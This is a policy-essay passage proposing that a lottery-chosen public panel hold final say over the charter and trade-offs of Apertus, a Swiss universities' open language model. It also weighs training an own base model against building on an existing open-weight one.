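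Swiss voters have some indirect influence, since they elect the parliament that approves the universities' budget and chooses the government. This influence is too distant to affect particular training decisions. The Apertus team chooses the data, the charter and the training methods. The public's most direct contribution was the survey about the charter, which did not bind the team.

The universities could change this without creating a new organisation. They could give a panel chosen by lottery the final vote on the charter and require the engineers to publish tests of each principle. When a principle reduced the model's abilities, the engineers would present the options and the panel would choose. Members might accept a model that is slightly worse at mathematics but follows the charter more closely. They would need independent technical advice to make that choice, but the advice would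 cost little compared with the computing.

A government that controls a public host's budget might object to the model's output about the government, so the panel would need protection similar to a public broadcaster's. Fixed terms, a budget set several years ahead and published reasons for any veto would make interference harder. Switzerland also could not decide for everyone who downloads the weights, although people elsewhere could train their own copies on different principles.

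The universities would also have to decide whether to keep building their own base model. Starting with a stronger open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.5, would save money and probably attract more users, but Alibaba would have made the pretraining choices. With their own model, the universities can let the public decide which languages and collections to include, but they may struggle to persuade people to use it. They could offer both for a time and apply the same charter and tests to each, so that users could see how much quality they were giving up for public control of pretraining.
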